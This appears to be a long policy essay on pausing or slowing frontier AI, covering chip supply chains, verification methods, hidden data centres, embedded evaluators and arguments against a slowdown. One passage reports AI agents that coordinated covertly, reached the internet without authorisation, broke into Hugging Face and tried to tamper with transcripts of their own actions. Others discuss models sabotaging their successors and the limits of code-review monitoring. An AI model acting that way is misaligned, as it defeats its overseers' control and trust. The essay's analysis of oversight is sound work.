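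The Toronto company Taalas has built an extreme form of inference-only chip, the HC1, with the weights of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B etched permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had independently tested this. The HC1 shows that the method works for a small model, but not that it would work for a frontier model, which is far larger. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade-press article, points out that nobody can correct or replace a model etched this way without making a new chip. A halt would remove the usual worry that the model will soon be out of date, but if users found a dangerous flaw in an approved model, the owners would have to throw the hardware away.

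The working paper estimates that the pause could last about ten years, mainly because so few companies can make AI chips. Three of its authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, give details in the opinion article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places.

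*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory. According to figures cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Inspectors would therefore do better to watch the packaging and memory plants, where nearly all output is for AI, than to look for AI chips among a logic factory's other products. The HC1, an inference-only chip, needs neither advanced packaging nor high-bandwidth memory. If larger inference-only chips could also do without them, limiting those two supplies would restrict training but not inference.

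The pause could also last because anyone who cheated would have to hide a very large operation. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheat would have to convince the world these chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

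China has also come closest of any country to building the whole supply chain at home, although Fithian says it can make only the second-best kind of lithography machine and still imports other components. Controlling Western suppliers would slow China if it refused to join, but wouldn't stop it. The plan therefore assumes that both countries want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other has. An agreement would have to cover Chinese chip factories as strictly as Taiwanese ones.

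The English version of the opinion article, in Mint, lists several weaknesses of a pause. It might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and the owners of approved models could become protected monopolists. More efficient training would also make cheating easier to hide. The article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves," where researchers could still use training-capable chips openly for declared work. That would let some safety experiments continue, but the preserves would need the closest inspection because they would hold the hardware that the pause was meant to eliminate.

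The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a less permanent arrangement between the same two countries. According to Semafor, it calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research while the industry builds the supports for safe development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, says its members are "not exactly de-growthers" and want the benefits of AI without the risks. A temporary pause is easier to accept and to reverse if it proves unnecessary, but being easier to reverse also means it gives each country less protection against a rival that is preparing to restart. The hardwired pause offers more protection, but only after factories have produced enough new chips to replace the old ones. In its early years it would depend on monitoring ordinary chips, just as a temporary pause would.

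*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a halt would require far less monitoring if it began before anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model. Its regime would ban training runs above a certain size, gather all large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, track chip production and restrict research that undermined the limits. Companies could run existing models freely, since these are not catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, including on any small cluster able to run that model.

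### What the two countries would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions. They are whether the declared computations happened as described, whether they complied with the rules, whether anybody used a declared data centre for undeclared work, and whether anybody has a hidden data centre. A cheat needs only one gap, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. For example, if inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a rational cheat would build a hidden site.

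Counting chips is most useful for detecting hidden sites. Manufacturers record what they sell, and Fithian points out that American businesses declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct its cost. Comparing those records with the chips at declared sites shows how many are missing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier developers. They would question staff and read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of compute use, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most compute and ask what each was for.

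Other methods check the computations more directly. A network tap records the data passing between chips, so that a verifier can test whether the traffic fits the declared work. Sensors can also measure a data centre's electricity use. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work on trusted computers, estimates how much power all of it should have taken, and compares the estimate with the measured use.

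With hardware attestation, the chip itself produces the evidence. Secure boot prevents the chip from starting with unapproved system software, and a secret key inside the chip signs a record of what the chip has run. A verifier can check the signature remotely, provided the owner hasn't tampered with the chip.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before counting began, if records are poor | Private estimates exist; an international register is only proposed |
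| Inspections | Banned training runs and experiments | Hidden sites and falsified records | Usable now, but needs both governments' consent |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Sites without the devices; banned work disguised as permitted work | In development, not proven against a state |
| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software or models on a chip | Older chips, tampering and secret flaws in the design | Basic features are on sale; versions secure against a state are only proposed |
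| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Ready to use; an international programme is only proposed |
| National intelligence | Large sites, purchases and plans | Small sites and the details of computations | Exists |

The verification methods that are ready now rely on people, and how well they would work is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knew about a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63%, but with ten it would be under 10%. A state that chose its staff for loyalty and threatened their families could lower these chances. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the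 other country's cooperation, but outsiders find that evidence harder to check.

Technical methods could give more certainty once they work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect devices outside the chip to arrive sooner than new features inside it. Engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all compute. Older factories could make these devices, perhaps with both the United States and China taking part so that each could trust the result. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's designs and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

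However, a network tap is useful only if somebody can interpret what it records. Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to prove from a cluster's traffic that it did the declared work and nothing else. They also want tests that detect code and data written to fool the reruns. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but these are far from proven against a hostile intelligence service.

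### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding undeclared chips is the part most likely to fail. They measure a site's size by its number of Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

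Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a computer program that identifies data centres from satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a state did try, they say, inspectors couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

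Sales records set a looser limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI had identified sites containing only 15% of the total.

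Controlling new production would make hidden chips easier to find. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, the two countries would need to find only the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need. This is perhaps the best argument for making chip production the centre of an agreement, even if the inference-only chips come much later.

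### Cheaper training

A fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. By Fithian's figures, training Astra took roughly 500,000 chip-months (100,000 chips for five months). A hidden site with 10,000 equally good chips would need just over four years to repeat that run, and about 42 years to complete a run ten times as large. By the ECI relation described earlier, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

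The table shows how long a halt could last before a hidden site could complete the tenfold run within twelve months.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Hidden site with 10,000 chips | Hidden site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (recent estimate) | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 9.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.2 times | 20.5 years | 7.8 years |

A ten-year pause therefore looks safe against a hidden site of 10,000 chips only if efficiency improves by less than about 1.45 times a year, roughly half the recent rate. Against a site of 100,000 chips, even an improvement of 1.2 times a year is too fast. These estimates are pessimistic in that a halt would stop most of the large experiments behind recent gains, hidden chips would wear out, and an H100 is slower than the chips that trained Astra. But a cheat might need less than a tenfold increase to reach a dangerous capability.

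The pause is more likely to last if it also slows research into more efficient training. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting such research, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting algorithmic experiments that need a lot of compute. But inspectors would struggle to detect this research, because ideas leave much less physical evidence than chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely. They see its role as ensuring that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

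A lower limit on training also has a drawback, because a hidden site could break it more easily. Among the eight proposals, the strictest bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Two others set the ban at 10²⁷. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the stricter limit in three days and the looser one in about eight years. However, a model trained just past the stricter limit would be far weaker than those already in use.

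Breakout time, the time a cheat needs to get from the permitted level of capability to a dangerous one, matters more. *AI Breakout Time* argues that this period shrinks as the permitted level rises, because each stronger model helps to build the next. On that view, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. A halt at a lower level would give inspectors longer to notice a breach.

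### Secrets

Inspection exposes things that both countries want to hide, including model weights, research methods and customers' messages. Some of those customers are military or intelligence agencies. The proposed technical solution is to let a verifier test the data without seeing it.

A device in the data centre would turn each piece of data into a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, and send only the string to the verifier. The string reveals nothing about the data but lets the owner prove later that nobody has changed the data. The owner would load the original data into a neutral data centre that both countries had jointly built and guarded. Its computers would confirm that the data matched the string, run the agreed tests and release only the result. The United States could confirm that a Chinese data centre had trained no forbidden model, but would not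 learn what the centre had been doing. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules credible without forcing companies or states to expose their secrets.

AI Frontiers would accept the exposure instead, arguing that research methods already leak through publications, job changes and spying, so inspectors would reveal little that a determined state couldn't steal. That is a fair point about today's methods, but stealing a secret still takes effort and may fail. Inspectors' read-only access to code could also help their government run a hidden project more efficiently, which would undermine the agreement. The argument is weaker still for customers' data, though inspectors could probably monitor training without reading much of it.

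Military data centres are a harder case, because exempting them would leave a place to hide a training run and opening them to inspectors could expose war plans. Harack and colleagues suggest research into monitored data centres built in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed locations. They also suggest that states might accept inspection of sensitive work more readily if it came after a delay. The delay would have to be much shorter than the breakout time, or the inspectors would arrive too late.

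### The time needed to build the tools

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, among them that algorithms would progress rapidly and that developers could spread a training run across many small sites with little loss. If the effort had begun at once, the tools would be ready in 2030, the last year in the AI Futures Project's range for when aggressive slowing should have begun. There is little sign that it did. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) describes the work as that of a small group of engineers, and Fithian says the tools will probably take some time to become solid.

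According to AI Frontiers, a slowdown needs no new technology. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different terms of access. If the two countries let each other's inspectors into their laboratories and data centres, they could start now, though with a real risk of missing hidden sites. If they insist on keeping their secrets, they will have to wait until verification devices work well enough. Much of the technical barrier therefore comes from the demand for secrecy, which a government might drop if it were frightened enough. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness, which could change quickly if AI caused serious disruption.

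Even without full access, an agreement could begin with a cruder method. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that where inspectors can't establish what a chip is doing, its owner can switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. Monitoring an idle data centre's network traffic would reveal no secrets, and its electricity meter is easy to read. Owners would lose the income from idle chips, so companies and governments would have a strong reason to pay for better monitoring. As each monitoring device passed its tests, the two countries could let more chips return to serving customers.

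## The case for stronger oversight as the first step

National limits and an international halt both depend on inspectors who can tell what is happening inside an AI company. Governments could build that capacity before they decide whether to slow anything down. Chan and colleagues list this capacity first among three priorities for policymakers, ahead of steering the acceleration and preparing society for it, though they call all three urgent.

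### A cheap step that pays off on any forecast

Oversight is a much smaller burden than a limit on pace. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A developer that admits outside assessors gives up some staff time and accepts a risk of leaks, but it can keep running its chips. Under the AI Futures Project's division of compute, by contrast, at most 5% of those chips would be left for making models more capable.

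Better information is also useful whichever forecast is right. If the strength of the core loop is about 0.5, the data would show that progress still depends on adding chips and people, and a government could avoid restricting research needlessly. If it is 1.1, the same data would give the earliest warning. The share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which developers keep private, would be especially informative. The loop probably can't sustain itself until that share reaches about half, so a reported share of 10% would be reassuring, unlike one of 60%.

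METR's study of Anthropic is the best example so far of what access to a company's internal data and staff adds. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

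Public evidence would probably not have revealed this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who saw only released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The estimate is still uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

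Most rules on the pace of AI research would need the same oversight capacity. An auditor would have to know a company's systems well to enforce a minimum share of compute for outside customers, or a waiting period before a new model is used in the research. A government that prefers to hold off until AI does a certain share of the research would need a reliable measure of that share. Training assessors and agreeing on definitions takes time. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to be too fast for ordinary policymaking, so they want governments to prepare beforehand.

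### What developers would have to report

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring AI developers to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Some of the information would help establish whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Developers would report how far their research is held back by shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow training runs, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

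Other indicators would show an explosion beginning, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Developers would also explain how they decide to deploy a research model more widely internally, where they use it in high-stakes decisions, how they supervise it and what incidents it has caused.

A company can look much more or less automated depending on what it counts. At Anthropic, AI accounts for over 80% of approved code but only 26% of research and development work. In informal polls, its employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company as a whole sped up roughly twofold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain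 is not the same as the company's. A useful report would therefore need fixed definitions and somebody able to check the numbers against the company's records.

Policymakers could also require an independent body to evaluate a model before its developer uses it internally. A test just before public release comes too late if the model has already spent months working on its successor. Chan and colleagues think the stricter duties make most sense for companies at the frontier of automated research or above some capability threshold, and admit the threshold will be hard to set.

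### Evaluators inside the company

Even with reports and tests, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to share. An evaluator embedded in the company for weeks or months can trace an odd result through the training records and question the staff involved.

The demand for such access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Chan and colleagues write that they coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Chan and colleagues also write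 that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra.

The terms for outside reviewers have improved quickly from a low starting point. METR did its early reviews of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that these reviews should not be called audits.

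In July and August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 61-page report for the company and only a broad summary for the public. The two groups could not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted the summary. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

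Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company redacted nothing.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access." NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.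 Only METR has these terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio works in a lower tier, on narrow questions, and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme is weaker. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access, though it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

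Apollo Research has a team of six for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

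Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

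One of Transluce's conditions is that it may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters especially for the core loop because those models are the most likely to be speeding up research. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them, but legislators and other developers won't.

### Who pays, and who sends the inspectors

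METR takes donations and refuses money from AI companies, though its website, *About METR*, acknowledges "significant free tokens," meaning free use of their models. Transluce is also working without payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the compute and equipment. Anthropic, however, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against other significant business ties of this kind. Accenture could do honest work on those terms, but a reader would find it hard to tell whether it had.

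Chan and colleagues name two American regulators of older industries as models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners in the largest ones. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

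Present oversight of AI is weaker than the comparison with nuclear inspectors and bank examiners suggests. Those inspectors and examiners work for the state, and the companies they inspect can neither choose nor dismiss them. Their agencies charge fees to the firms they supervise and can order a firm to stop an unsafe activity. An AI regulator could easily charge similar fees, which would remove most of the worry about assessors who depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess.

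Bank examination also offers a way to protect trade secrets. Examiners see nearly everything, but their findings generally stay between the bank and the regulator. METR writes for the public, so sensitive facts lead to disputes over redaction. An AI regulator could receive the full report under a duty of secrecy and publish a shorter one.

Nuclear inspection is a less helpful guide to the technical work. Reactor designs change slowly, and engineers have long experience of how they fail. An AI developer may replace its main research model several times a year, and assessors are still developing the tests for these models.

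### What stands in the way

The law barely covers internal deployment. Chan and colleagues find that some existing reporting requirements don't adequately cover the use of AI in a developer's own research, and that others don't specify which indicators the developer must report. They cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (January 2026) and rules from California, New York and the European Union. Because of these gaps, a company can comply without giving a government enough information to calculate anything like the loop strength. Embedded evaluation depends on contracts and on promises such as the voluntary White House Accord, so a company can narrow it or let it lapse.

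Qualified assessors are scarce. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic while others prepare two assessments at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The AI companies compete for the same people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather have them there than not.

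Secrecy is a harder problem than money, at least when an assessment is written for the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a good one, given the danger of leakage in Burtsev's model. But it also suits the company, and only someone who has seen the evidence can judge whether each redaction was necessary,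 which is another reason to send the full version to a regulator.

Assessors also depend on staff who feel free to talk. OpenAI has dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

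### Reviewers who can't keep up

Even a well-staffed team may not keep up with the work it reviews. METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models at about the same time. The problem is worse for individual code changes.

Suppose a developer's AI systems produce 10,000 changes a day, a careful review takes half an hour, and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day. Each reviewer then handles 12 changes, and reading everything would take about 833 people. If the volume doubles every six months, the developer will need 3,333 people a year later. (These figures, and those below, are invented.)

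Reading a random sample takes less work. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers notice half of the harmful changes they read. The last column also uses an assumed rate of one harmful change in 1,000, or 50 in a five-day week at the present volume.

| Share of changes reviewed | Reviewers now | Reviewers in a year | Chance of catching one particular harmful change | Chance of catching at least one of 50 in a week |
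|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 833 | 3,333 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 167 | 667 | 10% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 42 | 167 | 2.5% | 72% |

Checking a small sample works well for finding recurring faults but poorly for stopping a single act of sabotage, such as a model tampering with its successor. Reviewers could improve their chances by concentrating on changes to training data and security systems, where one bad change would do the most harm. AI could help pick out suspicious changes, though staff would then have to trust that AI.

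Six embedded evaluators who only read changes would cover 72 a day, less than 1% of the total. They would do better to test whether the company's own review works, for instance by planting faulty changes and counting how many the staff catch. METR suggests a similar study in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, to find out whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

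The example also shows that oversight can limit the pace of development. If a law required a person to review every change and the developer had only 100 reviewers, it could accept only 1,200 of the 10,000 daily changes. The developer would then have equally strong incentives to hire more reviewers and to shorten each review.

### Oversight without the power to stop

Critics can reasonably object that an evaluator changes little if it can only write about the dangers it sees. METR has already been close to that position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the later study that Anthropic had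 apparently also passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR had no power to make the company act on either judgement.

Oversight also risks replacing limits instead of preparing for them. NDTV notes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. A developer with on-site evaluators can answer every call for restraint by pointing to them, and a government can keep putting off limits while it waits for another study.

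Supporters reply that evaluators inform people who do have power. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, although neither group could compel it to. Courts, legislators and boards can't act on a danger they don't know about. A regulator that could stop research but couldn't see what it involved would be worse in some ways, since it could halt harmless work, miss dangerous work or, as Chan and colleagues warn, slow every company except a favoured one.

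This reply is convincing for faults that the company also wants to fix. It is much weaker when fixing the fault would mean losing the company's lead, and weaker still when a new model arrives every few months and a new law takes years. Oversight makes sense as a first step if the law that creates it also specifies what happens next. For example, a regulator could have the power to suspend a model's use in research whenever the developer refuses evaluators the access they need to assess it. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, and the developer could end the suspension by opening its records.

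## The case against slowing development

Some people who want firm oversight of AI research still oppose slowing it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in real control of AI companies. But in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he warns that fear of self-improving AI may lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness, or ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. President Trump opposes a slowdown outright. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he considers fears of AI going rogue overblown and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China." The Indian Express lists Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, among those who disagreed with Amodei's call.

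Opponents of a slowdown may argue that it is premature, harmful or impossible. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others. For example, if the core loop is weak, a slowdown may be premature, but it would also be easier to achieve.

### A loop too weak to run away

The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the most detailed case that the feedback loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. He still expects very fast progress, and superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Naam is writing about the forecast, but if he is right, the most urgent reason for slowing development no longer holds.

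Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's figures on real research tasks. Its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for January to July. On METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks, and a rule of thumb from Epoch AI implies about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam accepts that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too wide for that to explain.

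Naam also doubts that companies can make up the difference by running more agents. In October, he argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, in existing experiments, extra agents solve many problems faster but soon add little on harder ones. The economist Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

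METR's later study of Anthropic is the best reply to Naam's two essays. It attributes most of the recent acceleration to researchers who use AI as an assistant. A tool that needs frequent correction can still make its user far more productive, so OpenAI's 15-minute figure is good evidence against a fully autonomous feedback loop but much weaker evidence against a strong one.

The two estimates conflict if the speed-up lasts. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of strength *s* makes algorithmic progress 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast in the long run as it would be without feedback. Naam's range gives a gain of only 11% to 25%. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast and, according to Lorica, tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase to AI. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and sustaining that would require a loop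 strength of at least 0.4. Either Anthropic's loop is at least twice as strong as Naam thinks, or the speed-up will fade once AI has found the easier improvements. Neither explanation requires a loop strength above 1.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position gains from appearing to accelerate. Independent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before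 they answer. This acceleration could have happened without any automation of research.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly, in that a computer can check the results. The comparison is weakest for ideas that only a large training run can test, because those tests are slow and expensive.

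Nobody has shown the loop to be self-sustaining, and that part of Naam's argument still holds. Whether a slowdown is premature depends on its form. A halt would sacrifice just as much if the loop turned out to be weak, whereas the nine-month rule on using new models in research would sacrifice less. Waiting for proof is also risky because experts have underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

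### Lives and income lost to delay

A moral argument against slowing AI development is that it would delay benefits to the people whom better AI would help. If a cure arrives a year later, patients it could have saved will die in that year. Slower economic growth would also keep some people poor for longer.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI more capable than today's would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year halt would postpone the entire benefit by a year. The halt would then cost 6 million lives. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so if better AI would eventually raise it by a tenth, the same halt would also cost about $10 trillion. (The tenths are invented.)

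The assumption that a one-year halt would delay benefits by a full year is probably too pessimistic. Under the proposals described earlier, hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models, and most users are far from using everything those models can do. In 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, pointed out that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. New drugs also need clinical trials. If such steps already delay most of the benefits, a one-year halt might postpone them by only three months, and the loss would fall to 1.5 million lives and $2.5 trillion.

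These losses are still enormous, so they have to be weighed against the danger. If a loss of control would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, a halt that led to 6 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it lowered the chance of that outcome by 0.07 percentage points. Even if better AI would prevent every death in the world, the threshold would be only about 0.7 points. Opponents of a halt therefore can't rely on the number of patients alone. They also have to show that a halt would hardly reduce the risk, as someone who thinks the danger is negligible would expect.

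Delay could also make people less safe. In the model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a month's pause at the start of an AI takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and a pause that starts after nearly 16 months does net harm, because people go on living with an AI model that is already dangerous while researchers have little left to learn that would reduce the remaining risk.

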